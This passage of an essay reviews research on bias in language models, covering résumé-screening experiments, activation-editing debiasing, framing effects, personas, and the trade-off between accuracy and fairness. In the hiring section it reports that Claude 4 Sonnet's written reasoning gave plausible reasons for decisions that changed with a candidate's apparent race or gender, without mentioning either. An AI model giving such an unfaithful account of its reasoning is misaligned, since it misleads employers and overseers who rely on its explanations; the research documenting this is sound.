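How much bias can be removed from a system's output depends on the task. A speech recognition system has to transcribe a sexist sentence as it was spoken. A translation system has only slightly more freedom, because it can choose between wordings but not change the meaning. A photo captioning system can choose from many accurate captions, so it never needs to use a sexist one. For a photograph of a woman kitesurfing, it can write "woman kitesurfing" and should never write "disobedient wife".

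Google Translate shows both the appeal of this approach and its limits. In 2018 Google began letting users choose between "he" and "she" for isolated sentences such as the Turkish one about a doctor. This was sensible, because nothing in the sentence indicates which is right. It also didn't require Google to remove the system's link between doctors and men.

Yet the system still used "she" for John's brother, the nurse. Offering a choice works for a sentence on its own, where the gender is unclear. The longer passage has a right answer, but the system can find it only by linking the pronoun to the brother. Deery and Bailey concluded that Google's change was fairly superficial. A better correction would have to detect that the passage settles the gender, which is part of translating well and not just a final check for bias.

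A filter on a model's output can catch an insult because the offence is in the text, but bias in a decision about a person may not be visible there. A hiring system may reject an applicant with only the word "no", which doesn't show whether the answer would have been "yes" with another name. Someone has to compare the decision with others to detect the bias.

### A hiring test with realistic details

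In their main experiment, Karvonen and Marks had models decide whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points for all four open models tested. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged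 over the four instructions, and 15 for one combination of model, context and instruction.

The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Résumé experiments have found the opposite racial discrimination among human employers, and models reproduce the opposite stereotypes in word association tests. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Training against discrimination may have led the models to overcorrect, but the experiment did not test this. Either way, weakening only the familiar stereotypes might not fix the problem.

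Reasoning did not reliably help either. When the three commercial models reasoned before deciding, the gap found with Meta's details disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning gave plausible reasons for every decision without mentioning race or gender.

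The study is limited because most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description, its candidates were only Black or white and male or female, and its models were from 2024 and 2025. But it is strong evidence that an instruction may stop working when the surrounding text changes.

### Neutralising race and gender while a model runs

Karvonen and Marks' remedy acts on the model's internal activity. Methods that do this usually aim to remove bias from the model, but Karvonen and Marks used theirs for one kind of decision and did not try to erase everything the model had learned about race and gender. The model might still associate nurses with caregiving, for example.

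The method starts with pairs of texts that differ in the person's race or gender. The difference between the model's average internal vectors for the two groups gives a direction, much like the gender direction in a word embedding. While the model reads a résumé, the method changes each internal vector v like this:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and v·u measures how far v extends along it. The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose texts about white candidates average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black candidates average 5, so b is 4. Every vector's value along that direction is then set to 4, whether it started at 4.6 or anything else, and the rest of the vector stays the same.

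Hard debiasing would set the value to 0 instead. In early trials, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because 0 was far from the values their later layers normally receive. Moving everyone's value to the midpoint is a smaller change.

With this edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in the tests with company details. The edit also worked on résumés that revealed race only through a college, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using simpler, artificial texts. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

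Suppressing information in a model's internal activity is probably the most effective of the interventions tested in realistic hiring prompts, and it suggests that reducing bias and preserving performance are easier to combine than the debate about them implies. A developer can suppress information for one decision and leave it available for others, such as a medical question where sex matters. But the method requires access to that internal activity, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to open models. An employer who uses a commercial model through an online service normally doesn't have this access.

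### Changes in wording, persona and training

A company's description is not the only detail that can undo a correction. Lim and colleagues compared positive and negative wordings of the same question, such as who is good at a task and who is bad at it. They call the difference framing disparity:

framing disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

On the BBQ questions, bias was on average twice as large with negative wording as with positive wording. For questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means answers that contradict the stereotype. The average of the two is only 7.4, which hides most of the bias. A model would produce this pattern if it tended to name the disabled person whatever the question, since that answer follows the stereotype when the question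 is who is bad at something and contradicts it when the question is who is good.

The wording of a prompt can also reverse the direction of a model's bias. When a prompt asked Gemma-3 12B whether to grant something, the odds of a favourable decision were about 24% higher for non-binary people than for men, but they were about 22% lower when the question was phrased negatively.

Existing instructions against bias usually reduced average bias, but they often left framing disparity, the difference in bias between opposite wordings of a question, and sometimes increased it. In Lim and colleagues' own method, the model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite wording, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. On BBQ, this reduced average bias by 93% and framing disparity by 92%. The method needs four calls to the model for each question, and the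 main tests covered only models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Some developers give a model a persona, such as a kind and honest assistant, and might hope this makes it fairer. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They told each model to act as a character who was high or low in one of six personality traits. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire and the tone of their writing changed as expected.

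The personas mostly did not reduce bias. On BBQ questions, they left bias unchanged or increased it, and a persona low in honesty and humility had the worst effect on Llama. In open-ended writing, the tone often became more positive for every group, so the gap between groups stayed about the same in most of the 144 comparisons. Someone who measured the tone about only one group might have concluded that the persona had reduced bias.

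Personas also barely changed the models' word associations, which had average scores of 0.93 to 1.00 without a persona. This result is harder to interpret because the test records only which of two names a model assigns to each word, so an association could weaken considerably without changing any pairing. A model can also meet the independence goal without changing its associations. The BBQ results are therefore stronger evidence against debiasing with personas, although Feng and colleagues tested only short descriptions, and longer ones might work better.

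Later training can also undo a correction. Kaneko and colleagues found that debiased models relearned bias from new tasks. Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) studied this relearning in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*. They trained debiased versions of BERT on three ordinary datasets, varying the number of examples and the share that contained words about women. In most cases the models became more stereotyped again, and their bias right after debiasing was roughly the lower limit for their bias after further training.

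The researchers attribute the model's renewed bias to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. The new training undid some of the changes that debiasing had made to the model's attention heads, the components that relate words in a sentence to each other. Protecting the heads that debiasing had improved kept the model closer to its lower level of bias. The experiment used an old, small model and measured stereotyped associations, so it can't show how quickly a modern model would lose fair performance.

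### What a convincing test would contain

If an employer wants a model to choose candidates for interview, the test for bias should use the employer's own job descriptions, instructions and typical résumés, and measure the decision the employer will act on. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that several models with small gaps between groups still produced shortlists far from the ideal, which suggests that slight differences in score can decide who gets the top mark and a place on the list.

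The résumés should come in pairs that differ only in signs of the person's group. For example, a tester might use 1,000 résumés, each in one version with a typically Black name and another with a typically white name. If only the Black candidate gets an interview in 30 pairs and only the white candidate does in 10, the gap is 2 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.8 to 3.2. If the tester instead used 1,000 different résumés for each group, and about half of the candidates got interviews, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 4 points.

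The pairs also show that the decision changed with the name for 40 résumés, which the 2-point gap does not show. Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should run each résumé twice with the same name to estimate how many of the 40 decisions would have changed anyway.

The tester should try the model in more than one context. Three company descriptions, two levels of selectivity, positive and negative wordings, and answers with and without reasoning give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that such details interact unpredictably, so testing them one at a time could miss the worst combination. The tester should also report the results for each version separately, because a gap in favour of one group can cancel out a gap in favour of another. Some pairs should differ in a college or another indirect clue instead of a name.

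A model that treats groups equally also has to make good decisions. One that rejects every candidate has no gap between groups, but it is useless to an employer. When Karvonen and Marks told Claude 4 Sonnet to be highly selective in one of their tests, it rejected nearly every candidate, so they had to use an older model.

Zhang and colleagues guard against a similar problem by pairing unanswerable questions with answerable ones. In one example, Daniel and Susan both face hard mathematics questions in an interview, and the model has to say who is good at mathematics. With no further information, the right answer is "can't answer". The other version adds that Daniel gets everything wrong and Susan does so well that she gets the job, so the right answer is Susan. A model that always declines to answer would pass the first version and fail the second.

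Finally, the employer should repeat the test whenever the model, its training or its instructions change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models using the method that Kline, Rose and Walters had used on large American companies, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. The racial gap also disappeared or reversed, with the newer models treating Black and white candidates equally or favouring Black candidates by 0.37 to 3.01 points. An employer who had adjusted for GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for men and kept the adjustment after switching to a newer model could have discriminated against men.

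## Harms that remain when performance is unbiased

Whether it is enough to make performance independent of bias depends on which harms people want to prevent. If an employer's hiring model passes every paired test, the employer knows that it treats groups of applicants alike. But the same model may also write the company's training materials, and make every manager in them a man and every assistant a woman. The hiring tests would not detect this, because no applicant loses an interview over it.

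### Losing a job and being portrayed as an assistant

Researchers distinguish allocational harms from representational harms. As Blodgett and colleagues define them, a system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between social groups. It causes representational harm when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

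One faulty system can cause several kinds of harm. A detector of offensive language that misjudges African-American English can make people think worse of the dialect, lead platforms to remove more of its speakers' posts, and push speakers to change how they write. A detector that was equally accurate for every group of writers would reduce all three harms. The goal of making performance independent of bias therefore covers some representational harms, and Blodgett and colleagues classify unequal performance itself as a representational harm.

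Much of the surveyed research was unclear about which harm it was meant to prevent. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. About 16% mentioned both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocational one. The allocational harm was usually a hypothetical effect of stereotypes on a résumé-screening program, and it often went unmeasured.

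If a model's associations are a poor guide to its decisions, researchers can't assume that removing a stereotype will protect job applicants. But the stereotype may still demean people when it appears in a text, even if the model's performance is unbiased. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat such representational harms as important in their own right, because language is one way societies pass on beliefs about who ranks above whom.

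### Stories, pictures and advice

The independence goal is easiest to apply when a task has a right answer, such as the department a hospital report belongs to. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates fairness tests by whether they have such an answer. Descriptive tests cover facts. Normative tests cover what should happen, so their designers have to state the values behind the answers. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", don't specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, and neither do requests for stories.

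Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model for a story about a nurse, and all 1,000 stories are about women. No single story contains a mistake. The pattern is visible only across the whole set, so a tester would need a standard for judging it, such as the real share of women among nurses or equal numbers of women and men. Swapping "he" and "she" in the request wouldn't help the tester find the pattern, because the request contains neither word.

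The same problem occurs with generated pictures. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures of a financial manager. Observers judged 96 of the people to be White, and 85 of those to be men. Each picture is a plausible answer to the request, but together they suggest that financial managers are White men.

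Correcting such a pattern can make pictures worse. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports that rewriting the prompts for three image generators reduced a measure of stereotyping by about 61%, but could also make the pictures less relevant or less suited to the context. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. There is something close to a right answer for how German soldiers in the 1940s should look, but not for how "a financial manager" should look.

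Whether a person's group should affect the advice they get depends on the question. A man and a woman who ask whether to accept the same job offer should usually get the same answer, but pregnancy can change the right answer to a medical question. The developer has to decide when a person's group is relevant before testing whether the model uses it properly.

### Deery and Bailey's dilemma

Deery and Bailey distinguish two ways a system can be right. Its output is descriptively accurate if it reflects how things are, and normatively correct if it reflects how things ought to be. These standards can conflict for people too. The philosopher Rima Basu gives the example of assuming that someone is a member of staff because of their skin colour. In a place with a history of discrimination, this guess may usually be correct, but it is still wrong to make it.

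Deery and Bailey imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs out wrongdoing. It would spare viewers the sight of a robbery but hide the robber's face from the police. Debiasing a language model can similarly destroy evidence of how people talk about women. Leaving the model alone preserves the evidence but risks spreading the bias. They call this a dilemma because either choice has an ethical drawback.

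They give names to the four possible combinations:

| | Normatively correct output | Normatively incorrect output |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptively accurate model** | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| **Descriptively inaccurate model** | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

The dilemma arises only when the output is biased because the model is accurate. Early Kodak colour film, by contrast, showed darker skin badly because its makers matched skin tones to a white model. A better film would have been both more accurate and fairer. Likewise, correcting the translation that called John's brother "she" would remove both the bias and the mistake. The independence goal works best in cases like these, where fairness requires no loss of accuracy.

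Deery and Bailey think nobody can reach Utopia-land until people stop expressing bias in the texts that models learn from. This seems too strong, given their proposal to control bias in the output. An accurate model that offers both "he" and "she" for an isolated Turkish sentence already gives an acceptable output. But they are right that controlling the output doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone must still decide when an accurate output is unacceptable.

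### From speech recognition to search

How often that decision arises depends on the task. For the tasks that Deery and Bailey discuss, the independence goal would have these consequences:

| Task | What the goal would require | What it would leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Equally accurate transcripts for all groups of speakers, even of sexist remarks | Very little |
| Translation | The right gender wherever the text settles it | What to do when the text doesn't settle it |
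| Image captioning | Equally accurate captions whoever is in the picture | Which accurate details to mention |
| Dialogue | Equally accurate and useful answers for all users | How to answer questions about values |
| Search | Equally relevant results for all users | How the results should portray people |

In speech recognition, accuracy is also morally required. Deery and Bailey imagine someone following a speech by Donald Trump through live captions. If the captions turned it into an eloquent discourse on feminism, the viewer couldn't hold Trump accountable for what he said.

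An accurate caption can still be harmful. "Disobedient wife" could accurately describe the woman kitesurfing if her husband had forbidden it. A system could also routinely mention women's looks and men's jobs without making any errors. The independence goal would rule out this pattern only if the developer's standard covered which details a caption mentions.

A dialogue system has the most freedom, so Deery and Bailey expect the most from it. If someone asks how obedient a proper wife should be, it should never reply that she should be as obedient as a slave, though it may report that view if asked what Aristotle said on the subject. The two replies use almost the same words, but in the first the system would be endorsing them.

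Deciding what an image search should show is harder. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies. A search for "CEO" could match that proportion or show equal numbers of women and men. Anthis and colleagues mention a third possible standard, the proportion of women among chief executives where the user lives. Google changed its results to show more women, which may weaken a stereotype but also hides a disparity that people might want to correct. Deery and Bailey doubt that search results are accurate anyway, since Google's own choices and skilled users can both influence them. If the results are already inaccurate, showing more women sacrifices less accuracy.

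### Stereotypes spread by fair systems

A model can make fair decisions and still spread stereotypes in what it writes. Deery and Bailey describe two ways this amplifies bias. First, the model repeats stereotypes to many more people than wrote them, and repetition makes claims more believable. Second, some of those readers then write similar things, which become training text for later models.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe how stereotypes in a model's text can harm readers. People in a stereotyped group may suffer psychologically when they read the stereotype. Other readers may come to believe it, or believe it more strongly, and then discriminate. Text can cause these harms without being abusive. For example, calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" presents her as childish, and a list of forbidden words wouldn't catch it.

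Some evidence suggests that portrayals have such effects. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the growth of images online significantly worsens gender bias. Earlier research led by Guilbeault, cited in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), found that searching Google for images of occupations increased gender bias in people's beliefs and hiring preferences. These findings concern online images, so they are only indirect evidence about text from language models.

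Warning readers may not help much. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* reports an experiment in which telling people that a statement came from AI did not significantly change how long they took to process it or how much they agreed with it.

If portrayals influence hiring, stereotyped text can lead people to make unfair decisions. A company's hiring model could treat women fairly while managers who read the model's stereotyped text every day become less fair to them. A test of the model's own decisions would miss this. A defender of the weaker goal could reply that developers should also set a standard for portrayals and test the model against it. That is reasonable, but it makes the goal more demanding. For stories and pictures, a standard that limits stereotypes is close to the goal of removing bias, applied to the output instead of the model.

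### The value of keeping bias visible

Bias that remains in a model can also be useful. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argues that a model of human language should be able to reflect language as people use it. A model that had never seen a slur couldn't recognise one, so a filter built on it would let very toxic messages through. Scholars who study past societies or political speech need models that reflect the prejudices in those texts. Novelists need such models too, because their characters may use offensive words. Goldberg accepts that many applications shouldn't produce such language, but doubts that the solution should always be in the model rather than the application.

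Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that text from the web does not show how people in general use language. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls. Harassment drives some people off social media, and Twitter has suspended accounts that received death threats while leaving up the accounts that sent them. Developers then filter the text, which can remove still more of what marginalised groups write. Models trained on old text also preserve old attitudes, because a social movement can change how people speak faster than developers retrain their models.

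Deery and Bailey accept that a model trained on text from certain sites may be inaccurate about the wider population, though it may still be accurate about the people who use those sites. They add that better sampling wouldn't solve the whole problem. A more representative sample would still contain the prejudices that people express, so a model trained on everything anyone had ever said would still link nurses with women if people usually talk about nurses as women.

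A published comment on Goldberg's essay adds that even if the training text were representative, a model might produce offensive language more often than it appears in that text, and developers had no clear way to rule this out. Someone who wants to use a model as evidence about society therefore has to check both the text and the model.

The argument for keeping bias visible is strongest for researchers who know what they are looking at. Someone who asks for a bedtime story and gets another female nurse learns nothing about sexism in the training text. Controlling the output can also hide a bias from the public as thoroughly as removing it would. So anyone who defends the weaker goal because it keeps bias visible should want researchers to have access to the uncorrected model.

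### Fair performance of an unjust task

A system can perform equally well for every group and still cause harm if it should never have been given the task. Blodgett and colleagues criticise fairness research for assuming that automated systems should continue to exist and seeking only technical improvements. Some systems make predictions that communities don't want, or help institutions watch or censor those communities. Making surveillance equally accurate for everyone would do little for people whom the police already watch too closely.

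Criminal sentencing is a less extreme example. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will offend again, was more likely to give false high-risk scores to Black defendants than to white ones. A developer could try to equalise those errors, but that wouldn't answer Deery and Bailey's objection that such programs often use details of a person's upbringing, family and friends, which ought to be irrelevant to a sentence.

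This criticism applies equally to the goal of removing bias, because a program free of all bias could still carry out an unjust task. It therefore doesn't favor either way of debiasing, but it is a good reason to judge whether the task is just before testing the model.

### When treating everyone alike is unfair

Equal treatment can also ignore differences that matter. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) applies the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of colour-blind racism to research on algorithms. Bonilla-Silva describes four ways people make racial inequality seem reasonable while appearing neutral. They appeal to equal opportunity but ignore who has lacked opportunities, treat segregation as natural, blame inequality on a group's culture, or say that discrimination no longer matters much.

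A hiring test that changes only the name on a résumé can show that two people with the same résumé get the same answer, but not whether they had the same opportunity to gain the experience listed on it.

Wang and colleagues make a related objection to tests of language models. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring all differences between groups. But some differences are facts, such as that the draft in the United States applies to men and not women. Similarly, an American shop that bans headwear may forbid an interviewee to wear a baseball cap, but the law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab.

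They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups, and used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model draws the right distinction between groups in 600 of 1,000 cases that need one, and wrongly draws one in 200 of 1,000 cases that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score 0 on difference awareness.

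GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B were almost perfect on two older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would change its answer to say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

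More recent models can do better with a different procedure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a situation called for different treatment and then answer. This procedure produced the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But the score doesn't penalise unnecessary distinctions, and giving a model the right answer to the first step sometimes didn't improve its final decision.

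The objection is strong against any goal that requires identical outputs for every group, but weaker against the independence goal, which also requires correct answers. A model that says women are subject to the American draft is wrong, even if it treats the sexes equally. The goal therefore already requires a model to recognise differences when it answers factual questions, but for questions about what should happen, the developer first has to say which differences matter morally.

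### Uses that nobody has tested

Someone who builds a hiring system can test it on hiring, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know everything that people will do with it. Testing 20 uses in 10 countries for 5 characteristics, such as race and age, would take 1,000 tests, before counting combinations of characteristics. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no useful model can be fair across every population it might serve. They also point out that combining two fair models doesn't guarantee a fair system, which matters when a chatbot writes prompts for an image generator.

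Testers can also miss a group altogether. Bender, Gebru and colleagues note that an audit has to start from a list of social categories, and most audits have used categories from American law. A model could pass all of these audits and still disadvantage people because of a distinction that matters only in another country.

This is the best argument for continuing to reduce bias in the model itself. If developers weaken a stereotype before release, it is less likely to cause harm in an application they never hear about, though later training or a new setting may bring some of it back. Developers still need to test the model, because they can't be sure what they have missed. Anthis and colleagues want companies to share information about how people use their models, so that outsiders can test the most common and most harmful uses first.

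### Who should set the standard

Someone still has to decide what counts as good performance. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts. Many people would disagree, and a different answer from a model would reflect a different position on affirmative action rather than a factual error. Wang and colleagues take guidance from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged most, but they say that users with other values may prefer other tests.

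Standards that are less obviously political also involve moral choices. Men and women differ significantly in what they consider sexual harassment online, so if a program detects it, its judgments will match some people's views more than others'. Goldberg makes the same point about slurs, and complains that Bender, Gebru and colleagues present a left-leaning North American view as if no one could reasonably dispute it. But leaving a model as it is also favours the views of the people who wrote most of the training text.

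Deery and Bailey would weigh the harms case by case, but they don't say who should do this. At present, the companies that build the systems mostly do it. Blodgett and colleagues want the people a system affects to share in the decision, including whether to build it at all. This won't produce agreement, since members of a group also disagree with each other, but it would make it harder for a company to overlook a harm that its own staff never experience.

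The choice of which groups to compare can matter more than the choice of measure. Blodgett and colleagues repeat a story from the scholar Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The team was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and the employee asked about African-American English. The boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". Siri could have met the team's standard by understanding the three chosen dialects equally well and still have failed to understand many Black Americans.
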